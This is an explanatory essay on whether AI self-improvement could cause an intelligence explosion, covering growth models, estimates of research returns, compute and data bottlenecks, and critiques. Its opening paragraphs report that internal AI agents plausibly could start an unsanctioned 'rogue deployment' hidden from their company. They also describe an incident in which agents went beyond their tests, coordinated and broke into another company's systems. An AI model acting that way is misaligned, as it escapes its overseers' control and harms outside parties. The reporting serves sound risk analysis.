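METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it concluded that such agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge. Starting one is much easier than keeping it going while the company looks for it. In a 2026 incident that Chan and colleagues discuss, OpenAI's internal agents went beyond their assigned tests,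 coordinated with one another and broke into another company's systems.

The more copies a company runs, the easier it may be for a few unauthorized ones to go unnoticed. If a company runs the equivalent of 7 million workers, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2025, a thousand unauthorized ones would be one in 7,000. The company could still shut them down once it found them, as long as none had spread to computers it didn't control.

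## How self-improvement would speed up

Most of the AI workers in a developer's data center do what the company asks, including AI research. If that research produces better AI workers, the company can use them for the next round of research. That round goes faster only if the gain in labor outweighs the greater difficulty of finding further improvements.

### Once around the loop

A round of AI research might start with an idea for choosing training data. Someone writes the code, tests it on small models, works out why the first few attempts failed, and tries the best version on a bigger model. If it still helps, it goes into the next large training run. AI systems have taken over some of these steps more than others. According to Chan and colleagues, research staff at the leading companies now delegate core tasks to teams of AI systems, and some delegate all their coding. In some situations,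 AI is also better than experts at predicting which ideas will work. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails at some debugging jobs that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

AI workers' results can speed up further research in different ways. If they find a way to halve the arithmetic a model needs for each token, the same chips can run twice as many workers as soon as engineers install the new code. A better training method takes longer to help because the company must first train a model with it, but the new model may be able to do things the old one couldn't. AI can also rewrite the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, notes and instructions.

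Ord estimates that one cycle of self-improvement takes seconds for a harness, months for a new training method, and decades for a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest details on chips. The fastest cycles are probably not the most powerful. For example, a model that keeps rewriting its own harness is likely to run out of useful changes soon, because the model itself stays the same.

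Older technologies had feedback loops too. Faster computers have long helped engineers design faster chips, and no explosion followed. Chan and colleagues think AI may be different because it would do more of the work. A chip-design program helps an engineer, whereas an AI that does research can replace a human researcher. As AI takes over more of the research, each software advance speeds up a larger share of it.

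AI can also become more capable without speeding up its own improvement. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving AI, distinguishes a system's skill at its tasks from the mechanism that proposes, tests and selects changes to it. For example, a company could release a better coding model every few months without improving the procedure that produces these models. The improvements then wouldn't come any faster.

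### The growth equation

The simplest mathematical model of the loop treats AI's ability as a single number, A, whose growth depends on its present level:

dA/dt = kA<sup>p</sup>

The left side is the speed at which A rises. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the growth exponent p determines how strongly current ability affects further growth.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA<sup>p−1</sup>. When A doubles, this rate changes by a factor of 2<sup>p−1</sup>. At p = 2 it doubles, so the next doubling of A takes half as long. At p = 0.5 it falls, and the next doubling takes 41% longer. If the first doubling takes a year, the outcomes are very different:

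| p | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings | When A becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 1,023 years | Never |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 75 years | Never |
| 1 | The same | 10 years | Never |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times | 3.3 years | After 3.4 years |
| 2 | 0.5 times | Just under 2 years | After 2 years |

If p = 1, A grows exponentially, like money earning compound interest at a fixed rate. If p is below 1, A keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If p is above 1, A grows hyperbolically and reaches infinity in a finite time.

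Nothing in the world can follow a hyperbola all the way to infinity, so some economists choose equations that exclude this kind of growth. Sandberg considers that too strict, because a model can describe the near future well without holding forever. The equations of gravity also produce infinities, which only mark where the theory stops applying. The economist Michael Kremer found, for example, that for most of history the human population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size, which corresponds to p = 2. Several researchers fitted hyperbolas to the population figures, and the fit was good until about 1970, when growth began to fall behind the curve.

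Some growth is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. Suppose there are A researchers, and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of A because a larger community offers more results to build on. Total progress is then proportional to A log A. Ord shows that under this rule A eventually outgrows every exponential but is finite on every date. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defended the rule in a 2003 discussion with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, saying he couldn't see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But A log A is a very narrow case among equations of this type, and a little duplicated work among the researchers would make growth slower than this.

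### Where the exponent comes from

Most recent work derives p from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth:

dA/dt = δL<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup>

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for their productivity. The exponent λ reflects crowding. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast, because they duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way. The exponent β reflects ideas getting harder to find. If the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A divides its percentage growth rate by 2<sup>β</sup>, so at β = 1 the rate halves.

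A fixed research staff therefore can't sustain even exponential growth. In Jones's account, technology kept growing exponentially because the population did, which supplied more and more researchers. AI could supply them much faster. Suppose AI does all the research, C is the amount of compute available to run it, and A is its efficiency, meaning the amount of research labor that each unit of compute provides. Then L = CA, and Jones's equation becomes

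dA/dt = δ(CA)<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup> = δC<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1+λ−β</sup>.

If the hardware stays fixed, δC<sup>λ</sup> is a constant. This is the growth equation again, with

p = 1 + λ − β.

Each doubling of A now multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>λ</sup>, because it adds labor, and divides it by 2<sup>β</sup>, because ideas become harder to find. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β. Researchers usually express this as the ratio r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. If β is positive, r is above 1 exactly when p is.

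The ratio r is the number of times AI efficiency doubles each time the total amount of research done so far doubles. Suppose r is 1.4 and there is no crowding. Doubling total research then raises efficiency 2.6-fold, so the same chips can run 2.6 times as many researchers. The next doubling requires twice as much work as the last one, but the larger workforce completes it in 76% of the time. If r is 0.7, the workforce grows only 1.6-fold, and the next doubling takes 23% longer than the last.

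Papers on this subject use the letter r for both quantities. Chan and colleagues use it for the ratio λ/β, while Ord uses it for the exponent p = 1 + λ − β. The two are always on the same side of 1, so either is enough to determine whether progress would accelerate. They can otherwise be far apart, because p − 1 = β(λ/β − 1), and the ratio alone doesn't determine how sharp the acceleration would be. If the ratio is 1.4 and β is 0.5, p is 1.2 and each doubling of A takes 87% as long as the one before. If β is 2, the same ratio gives a p of 1.8, and each doubling takes 57% as long.

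### Estimates of the returns to research

Nobody has yet observed a fully automated AI laboratory, so estimates of r come from research done by people. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, 2025) compares how fast software in a field has become more efficient with how fast the research effort has grown. If efficiency doubled three times while effort doubled twice, r is 1.5. Eth and Davidson then suppose that AI does all the research, so that labor grows with the efficiency of the software. If r stays above 1, labor grows fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of further improvements, and progress accelerates even if the hardware stays the same.

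Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for three subfields of AI and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and Tom Houlden, uses a figure from computer vision, the field that teaches computers to interpret images. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho studied chess programs in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares these results with a new estimate based mainly on the cost of running language models:

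| Source | Field or method | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Forethought | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Eth and Davidson | Efficiency growth compared with research growth | None given | 1–4 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly running costs of language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

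Ho and Whitfill's third subfield was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. Its 90% interval runs from 0.38 to 2.71. Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values well below 1, at which progress would slow down.

The measurements are also doubtful. Ho and Whitfill warn that the debate rests on data and assumptions "shakier than most people realize", and think experiments are the best way to get better evidence. They measured research effort by counting the different authors who published papers in each subfield. This leaves out people in neighboring fields whose ideas the subfield used, which distorts r unless both groups grew equally fast. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide their research spending among staff, experiments and AI workers, since outsiders can't see this.

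Growing hardware may have inflated the estimates too. AI companies bought far more compute during the same years in which their software improved, and some improvements pay off mainly at large scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by retraining older designs with and without particular innovations. According to Tadepalli, the team could explain a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefits depend on scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, which leaves a factor of only 2.6 for the other changes. That figure is probably too pessimistic for a company that already owns huge data centers, because it could find more methods that work only at that scale. Even so, past gains may not be a good guide to progress on fixed hardware.

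Other errors go the opposite way. Most estimates leave out improvements developers make after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools better. The economic models could also be wrong at the extreme growth rates considered here, since economists have tested them on economies growing by a few percent a year.

Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's results to estimate how fast progress would accelerate. The averages across the three subfields were λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so p is 1.39 and each doubling of A takes about 76% as long as the one before. Software now doubles the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. If the first automated doubling takes that long, nine doublings take

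4.5 × (1 − 0.76<sup>9</sup>) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then, progress would be a little more than ten times as fast as it is today, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The calculation's λ of 1.40 is odd. If λ stands for crowding, it can't be above 1, but 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ord and Tadepalli both cap λ at 1. Tadepalli also explains that the data determine the ratio λ/β much better than either number separately, because A has no natural unit. If λ is 1 and the ratio stays the same, β is 0.72 and each doubling takes 82% as long as the last. The pace then reaches ten times today's after about 23 months instead of 17. The result therefore doesn't depend much on λ, but it depends heavily on r, since the pace would never change if r were 1.

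The calculation also starts from today's pace, although progress might jump as soon as AI takes over the research. In Forethought's model, this initial speed-up is separate from r, so an r below 1 rules out a runaway but still allows a temporary burst of progress. Suppose r is 0.7, β is 1 and automation immediately makes progress five times as fast. Each doubling then takes 23% longer than the last, and the pace falls back to today's after about 16 months. By then, AI would have made as much progress as would take nearly three years at today's pace.

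### Why the rounds must keep getting shorter

In the example Yudkowsky used in 1996, computing speed doubles after two years, then after one more year, then after another six months and so on, reaching infinity at the end of year 4. Ray Solomonoff, one of the first AI researchers, had already worked out the same example in *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* (1985).

Solomonoff's full model, which Sandberg describes, also includes money. It counts people and machines as one community of computer scientists. Spending on AI enlarges the community, and a larger community makes computing power cheaper at a faster rate. Suppose that computing power per dollar initially doubles every four years, and that each year's spending would buy, at the starting price, as much AI labor as the whole human community provides. The model then reaches infinity after about 4.6 years, or after about 21.5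 years with a hundredth of the money. Cutting the budget by 99% makes the wait less than five times as long because most of the growth comes from the feedback between the size of the community and the price of computing power.

Moravec studied how weak the feedback could be and still reach infinity in a finite time. In his first model, computers became exponentially faster as knowledge grew, and knowledge grew as fast as the computers could produce it. This model reached infinity easily, but he decided it was far too optimistic and tried weaker relationships. Suppose the first generation of machines needs a year to design the next, and the n-th generation works n<sup>2</sup> times as fast as the first. The rounds of design take 1 year, 1/4 of a year, 1/9 of a year and so on, and an infinite number of them take only 1.64 years. If the n-th generation is only n times as fast, the rounds take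 1 year, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Ten rounds take 2.9 years and a million take 14.4, but the total has no upper limit, so an infinite number of rounds would never finish.

These examples all assume that a round can become as short as anyone likes. In practice, training a model or running an experiment takes some minimum time. Suppose no step in Solomonoff's example can take less than three months. The first four steps are the same as before, and then the two versions separate:

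| Capability compared with the start | With no minimum | With a minimum of 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Month 24 | Month 24 |
| 4 times | Month 36 | Month 36 |
| 8 times | Month 42 | Month 42 |
| 16 times | Month 45 | Month 45 |
| 32 times | Month 46.5 | Month 48 |
| 64 times | Month 47.25 | Month 51 |
| 1,024 times | Just before month 48 | Month 63 |
| Infinite | Month 48 | Never |

At month 48, the version with a minimum has reached only 32 times its starting level. From month 45 it grows exponentially, doubling every three months, which is still a 16-fold increase every year.

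Ord's paper of August 2026 turns this example into a theorem. He calls the time needed to go once around the loop the generation time. The theorem treats improvement as a series of separate rounds and gives two conditions for infinite growth by some date:

- The generation times of all the rounds add up to a finite total.
- The gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

The proof uses the sum of the generation times. If the sum is infinite, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so A stays finite. If the sum is finite, infinitely many rounds finish within that time, and A passes every level unless the gains shrink fast enough to have a finite sum.

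If rounds stay long, A can't become infinite in a finite time, however much each round adds. Suppose A starts at 1, every round takes three months, and each round adds A<sup>2</sup> to A. A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and after 15 months it is about 3.3 million. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A is still finite on every date. In the corresponding continuous equation, with p = 2, A becomes infinite at the end of the first round because each tiny gain immediately starts producing further gains. In reality, a half-finished training run doesn't improve anyone's research. But if each round takes half as long as the last, A does become infinite in a finite time, even if every round adds only one unit.

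Ord considers growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite to be the normal case once the rounds take time, though it was a narrow exception among the continuous equations. Faster-than-exponential growth in the data is therefore not enough to predict that growth will become infinite. If AI ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, and the rate kept rising by ten percentage points each month, ability would never become infinite. Someone who relied on the growth equation might still conclude from those three months that p was above 1 and calculate a date for infinity.

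The doubling time can also fall while the generation time stays the same, because a company may release models on the same schedule as before while each one improves on the last by a larger factor. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, efficiency doubles about every two weeks when the pace reaches ten times today's. If new models still came out every three months, each would have to be roughly a hundred times as efficient as its predecessor. The acceleration therefore requires either enormous improvements from one model to the next or much less time between models.

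Eth and Davidson considered how AI might shorten the time between generations. If each generation could train and run the next one a little faster, the following generation would arrive sooner, and so on. They don't suggest that this could continue forever, and Ord expects the generation time to reach a minimum. He finds it quite plausible that each round would still multiply A by the same factor. Growth might then speed up while AI replaces people in the loop, settle into a much faster exponential once the rounds can't get any shorter, and eventually level off. He suggests that regulators require companies to report their generation times, because these may be a better guide to the course of an explosion than a few months of rising test scores.

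The process could still be fast. Even if AI only made research a constant ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year.

### More workers or better ones

In most of these models, A measures efficiency, so as A grows, the same chips can run more workers of the same kind. Ord points out that this is really a "labour explosion". He regards it as something of a lower bound, because the AI workers could also spend part of their time making AI more intelligent, and presumably would when that helped more.

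Intelligence is much harder to put into an equation, since nobody agrees on a scale for it. The Elo ratings of chess programs, for example, have risen roughly in a straight line. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the programs' odds of winning against a fixed opponent have risen roughly exponentially. Whether progress counts as faster than exponential may therefore depend only on the choice of scale. The date at which a quantity would become infinite depends less on the scale, because its logarithm would become infinite at the same time.

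Some measures could become infinite without anything dramatic happening. METR's time horizon, for example, would become infinite if AI stopped making mistakes on the kinds of tasks in the test. Ord notes that such a system could still be less creative than a person or need far more examples to learn something new.

Using efficiency in place of intelligence also implies that enough weak researchers are as good as a strong one. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe, because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Chan and colleagues allow for AI that becomes more capable rather than cheaper, but they do so by assuming that greater ability is equivalent to a proportionally larger number of researchers, which they admit is questionable.

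Tadepalli's model separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work that a unit of compute does on those tasks. Doing a task better counts as efficiency because the model assumes that, within a task, higher quality is interchangeable with using less compute. People do the tasks that AI can't, and the tasks depend on one another. For example, new code requires someone to decide what to test.

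In this model, an explosion on fixed hardware requires both kinds of progress. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit research output. When AI can do half of the tasks, output can't exceed about six times what the human staff could produce alone, however many copies the company runs. At 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times. Both figures depend on Tadepalli's main assumption about how far one task can substitute for another. If only capability improves, AI can do more tasks, but the company has to spread the same amount of AI labor over them.

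The two kinds of progress have separate returns, and the lower one determines whether research accelerates. For efficiency, Tadepalli combined several estimates of how fast software has reduced the compute needed for a fixed level of performance, which together suggest a gain of about 2.5-fold a year, or 1.33 doublings. Research staff at the leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year, or 1.24 doublings. Dividing 1.33 by 1.24 gives the 1.07 in the table above, barely enough for acceleration.

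For capability, Tadepalli used METR's time horizons and the range of task lengths in its tests. If research work has a similar mix of short and long tasks, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work left to people. Only about 46% of the horizon's growth counts, because the rest came from more hardware. Even so, the returns are 3.45, well above the threshold.

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible range of each input. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. The reverse happened in 7%, and both fell short in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on how wide a range each input is given. The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust, because efficiency had the lower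 returns in 80% of the combinations. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of combinations with the fastest efficiency growth and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

The answer therefore depends largely on these returns, which nobody has measured well. If only the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale counted, efficiency would grow by about 9% a year and its returns would be about 0.1, so progress on fixed hardware would soon become very slow. If software were responsible for the whole 13-fold yearly fall in the cost of AI that Epoch AI measured, the returns would be about 3, and progress would accelerate very sharply as long as capability kept up. Neither figure is likely to be right, because new methods can still depend on scale and some of the fall in cost came from cheaper hardware.

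Tadepalli's way of counting may also understate what better minds could do. If AI became much better than any person at choosing which research to pursue, this would appear in the model only as higher efficiency on one task. But choosing well can make every other task in the laboratory more productive, and some forecasters expect such judgment to be a main driver of an intelligence explosion. The model also always leaves some share of the research to people, so it can't cover what would happen once AI did all of it.

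## What could slow or stop the loop

Tadepalli's 49% is based only on the chips that run AI workers. A company also needs chips to test the workers' ideas and to train the next model, and a shortage of these could prevent an explosion that the calculation allows. Chan and colleagues name three obstacles besides compute and the growing difficulty of finding ideas (represented by the exponent β): slow processes such as training runs, tasks that are hard to automate, and a lack of data.

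### Chips for experiments

If every idea in AI research needs a large test, adding researchers only lengthens the queue for chips. Researchers and chips are then what economists call complements, like bakers and ovens. A bakery with one oven gains little by hiring nine more bakers, because the oven still holds the same number of loaves. But thought can partly substitute for experiments, as margarine can for butter, if it helps researchers avoid tests that would have failed.

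The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. It is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. If research compute K and labor L count equally, the usual formula is

research effort = (½K<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + ½L<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>)<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>.

Suppose K and L both start at 1, and AI then multiplies the labor while the compute stays the same. Research effort grows as follows:

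| Labor | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 times | 1 | Just under 2 | 100 | 2,550 |

At σ = 0.5, even an infinite workforce would only double the research effort.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, found that with fixed hardware and σ above 1, the earlier condition that r must be above 1 doesn't change. If σ is below 1, progress can run away only if ideas get easier to find as AI improves. They consider this implausible because a fixed staff of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

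Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, which measures how easily compute can replace labor, from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent on each between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in those years. When that happens, a company that can easily replace labor with compute spends a larger share of its money on compute, while a company that needs the two in fixed proportions spends a smaller share. The four companies bought so much more compute per employee that the estimate of σ was 2.58.

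They then repeated the analysis, counting experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw compute. Suppose a company has 1,000 units of research compute and its largest training run uses 100, so it has enough for ten full-size experiments. A few years later it has 100,000 units, but its largest run uses 10,000, so it still has enough for only ten. Measured this way, experiments became more expensive relative to wages, yet the companies still shifted their spending toward compute, as they would if they couldn't do without the experiments. The estimate of σ was now −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate was not statistically different from zero. If σ is zero, a million extra AI researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

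The disagreement between the estimates therefore depends on how large a useful experiment has to be. Cheaper compute lets researchers run many more experiments if results from small models reliably predict what will work in large ones, but it may not allow any more if tests have to grow with the largest models. More efficient algorithms don't solve this, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the largest training run in the same proportion.

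The data are too weak to decide between the two. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. As a result, the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changes in their data, and we can't tell how companies would respond if it did. The higher estimate is also insecure, because σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the threshold, when they calculated compute prices differently.

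Chan and colleagues reply that developers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and that further research might improve these predictions. But the predictions would have to keep improving. If tests at a thousandth of full size are good enough, the company can run a thousand times as many experiments, but this is a one-time gain. Some advances need few or no experiments. For example, a researcher can prove, without training a model, that a faster way of multiplying matrices is correct.

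### How long training takes

Training a leading model can take three months or more, which limits how quickly one generation can follow another. Chan and colleagues describe two ways around this limit. Developers could keep improving the same model after its main training, for instance by training it further on problems it has solved or giving it better tools. They could also make training more efficient. If a new method needs half as much computation, a 90-day run takes 45 days on the same chips.

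Faster progress also gives companies a reason to choose shorter runs. A long run is stuck with the methods it started with, so a rival that starts later with better ones can overtake it. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues used this reasoning in *The Longest Training Run* (2022) to estimate how long runs would become. In a simplified version, the hardware is fixed and training methods become twice as efficient every T months. For a run that lasts m months and ends on a given date, the result is proportional to

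m × 2<sup>−m/T</sup>.

This is largest when the length, m, is about 1.44 times the doubling time, T. With today's doubling time of 4.5 months, the best length is about 6.5 months. If progress were ten times as fast, the best length would be about 20 days.

The 20-day run uses only a tenth as much computation, so better methods have to make up the difference. Chan and colleagues calculate that methods would be roughly 360 times as efficient by the time progress was ten times as fast, which is more than enough. Long training runs are therefore a weaker obstacle than they first seem, at least until individual experiments become the slowest step. But nobody has shown how far the workarounds can go, and neither can reduce the generation time to zero.

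### The tasks left to people

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 90 days of the work instantaneous. The other ten days of work remain, so the project goes at most ten times as fast. If AI instead does its part ten times faster, the project takes 19 days, which is about five times as fast. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

The last few tasks to be automated add the most speed. Automating 90% of the work makes a project up to ten times as fast, and automating 99% makes it up to 100 times as fast. A company could therefore automate most of its research and speed up only moderately, then speed up much more as it automated the last tasks.

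Charles Jones, whose equation underlies most models of the loop, calls the slow tasks "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), he points out that a desktop computer user now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive. A person still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can then invert it almost instantly.

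*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds this idea into a model of the whole American economy. Tasks in the model are complements, so the scarcest task limits output even if machines do everything else in unlimited amounts. Machines also take over some of the work of producing new ideas, which leads to more automation and then more ideas. Growth accelerates for at least 50 years, but slowly. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, once machines have taken over the last tasks that limit output.

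These dates depend on how quickly automation spreads. To measure its past speed, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research which tasks machines had taken over each year, a step they call "heroic". The blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects automation to come earlier. It predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) also attributes much of the gap between economists and AI companies to weak links.

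An economy includes haircuts, house building and care for the elderly, so it probably has more stubborn weak links than an AI laboratory. Software development is a closer comparison. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that finish a task alone. Developers who used all three produced much more code, but the gain shrank at each stage on the way to a finished product:

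| What the researchers counted | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The researchers say releases lagged mainly because people still had to review the code and launch the software. They also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise in any.

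The study is good evidence that the amount of AI-written code is a poor measure of how fast research is going. It is weaker evidence about how fast research could go. The number of releases doesn't show how much each one improved the software, and the study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, the kind that matters in an AI laboratory. Unlike a new app, a better training method also doesn't need to find users to be useful.

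Demirer and colleagues found an elasticity of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which would matter a great deal if it also held for AI research. In Tadepalli's model, when AI does a share *a* of the tasks, research can go at most

(1 − *a*)<sup>−1/(1−σ)</sup>

times as fast as with people alone. For a share of 90%, Tadepalli's own σ of 0.61 gives the limit of about 370 times mentioned earlier. Demirer's 0.25 lowers it to about 22, and a σ of zero gives the tenfold limit of Amdahl's law.

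Even the lower figure wouldn't rule out an explosion, because AI's share of the tasks can keep rising. With a σ of 0.25, Tadepalli's returns to capability fall from 3.45 to about 1.8, still well above 1. Chan and colleagues also cite a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and others in which AI automates research on both software and hardware. In that model, fast enough automation can cause an explosion despite the hard tasks. We lack evidence about which tasks will stay hard. If AI kept taking over coding and analysis but never learned to choose a research direction, its share would stop rising, and the remaining tasks would cap the speedup, as Amdahl's law describes.

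### Data and slow feedback

AI models have learned mostly from text on the internet and examples written by experts. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. Experts may also find it hard to write useful examples for a system that is better than they are.

In mathematics and coding, developers also get data by having a model attempt many problems. Software checks the answers, and the model learns from the attempts that succeeded. AI research partly suits this method, since an agent can change a training program, run it, and see whether the new model does better. In biology, checking an answer may require laboratory experiments or following patients for several years.

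The AI researcher Cindy Wu objects that somebody first has to choose what to measure. If the measure is poor, a system learns to score well without gaining the ability people wanted. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, replies that good measures of general progress exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also suggests testing whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

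Patel backs this up with a study he paid for, which compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in early, general training than better designs did. The data improved mainly because AI researchers filtered it better and generated more of it artificially. They didn't need expertise in other subjects to do this, so an AI that replaced them might not need it either.

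His evidence covers only the early stage of training, and models still learn some skills from tasks that specialists prepare. Wu's objection is also consistent with the models' failure to design useful evaluations for METR. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) similarly disputes the inference that general superintelligence would arrive soon after AI took over AI research. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. If Reed is right, the loop could run fast but produce systems that are extremely good at tasks a computer can score and much less capable at other tasks.

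The time physical experiments take is another limit. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated an agent that makes discoveries by testing one hypothesis at a time. The agent's intelligence determines only how often it picks the best available hypothesis instead of a random one. If an ordinary agent picks the best one 10% of the time and 1% of the hypotheses are useful, about 11% of its tests succeed. An agent that always picks the best makes discoveries about nine times as fast, and it could never be more than ten times as fast, whatever share of the hypotheses were useful. Greater intelligence doesn't shorten each test, so even the perfect agent needed 902 units of time in simulations with slow tests, as in a physical laboratory, compared with 9.4 when tests were a hundred times faster, as on a computer.

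The tenfold limit follows from choosing 10% for the ordinary agent, so it isn't a discovery about intelligence. Real researchers can also run many tests at once, invent quicker ones or learn more from old results. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, has spared biologists many measurements. But it learned from shapes that biologists had spent decades measuring, which supports Luuk's point that somebody has to collect the evidence at some stage.

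Luuk makes an exception for purely digital work, which includes most AI research, so slow physical tests are unlikely to stop a software-driven explosion. They could delay what comes after it, such as new medicines and chip factories.

### The general case against an explosion

In a 2024 paper in *Philosophical Studies*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues against Good's version of the singularity hypothesis. He says that anyone who predicts such accelerating growth needs very strong evidence, because growth rarely accelerates for long. New ideas become harder to find, some part of the process usually becomes a bottleneck, and physical resources run out. He also notes that exponential increases in computing power have brought only roughly steady improvements in chess, Go and weather forecasting.

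Thorstad's most precise criticism is of Chalmers's assumption, in the step from AI+ to AI++, that each increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a 10% gain in intelligence made a machine only 5% better at designing its successor, the gains would shrink from one generation to the next. Thorstad finds little support for the assumption, and it is not obviously true.

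Thorstad's other arguments are less decisive. Whether progress looks steady or exponential can depend on the scale used to measure it, as the ratings of chess programs show. Thorstad also cites the finding that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But the density kept doubling because the industry hired the extra researchers. In AI research, AI could do the work of those extra researchers, as Eth and Davidson assume. And an explosion that compressed ten years of progress into one would not have to accelerate for long. Thorstad's demand for strong evidence is most persuasive against the claim that AI will become almost unlimited in intelligence.

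In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) concluded that the record up to November 2025 contained "exactly zero instances" of the intelligence explosion Good described. He wrote that people had conceived every major new design, that no AI had kept improving itself without human direction, and that progress had not suddenly accelerated. Spending on AI research had risen from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

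Two of these findings were weak even in 2025. Leading models already answered about 90% of the MMLU questions correctly, so another gain of 16 points was impossible. El Louadi's chart showing no upward bend in progress plotted calculated rather than measured results. He used the growth of training compute and a known formula to calculate how well models of that size should predict text. A better algorithm could not have changed this line, so it would have looked the same whether or not AI had begun to speed up its own development.

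Evidence from 2026 also weakens El Louadi's conclusion. METR's time horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, down from about seven. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, where standards can be lower than in the main program. In another case, AI systems working on their own found better solutions to an AI safety problem than human experts had. El Louadi is still right that nobody has seen a system repeatedly improve itself without people, and he acknowledged that data ending in 2025 couldn't rule out a later acceleration.

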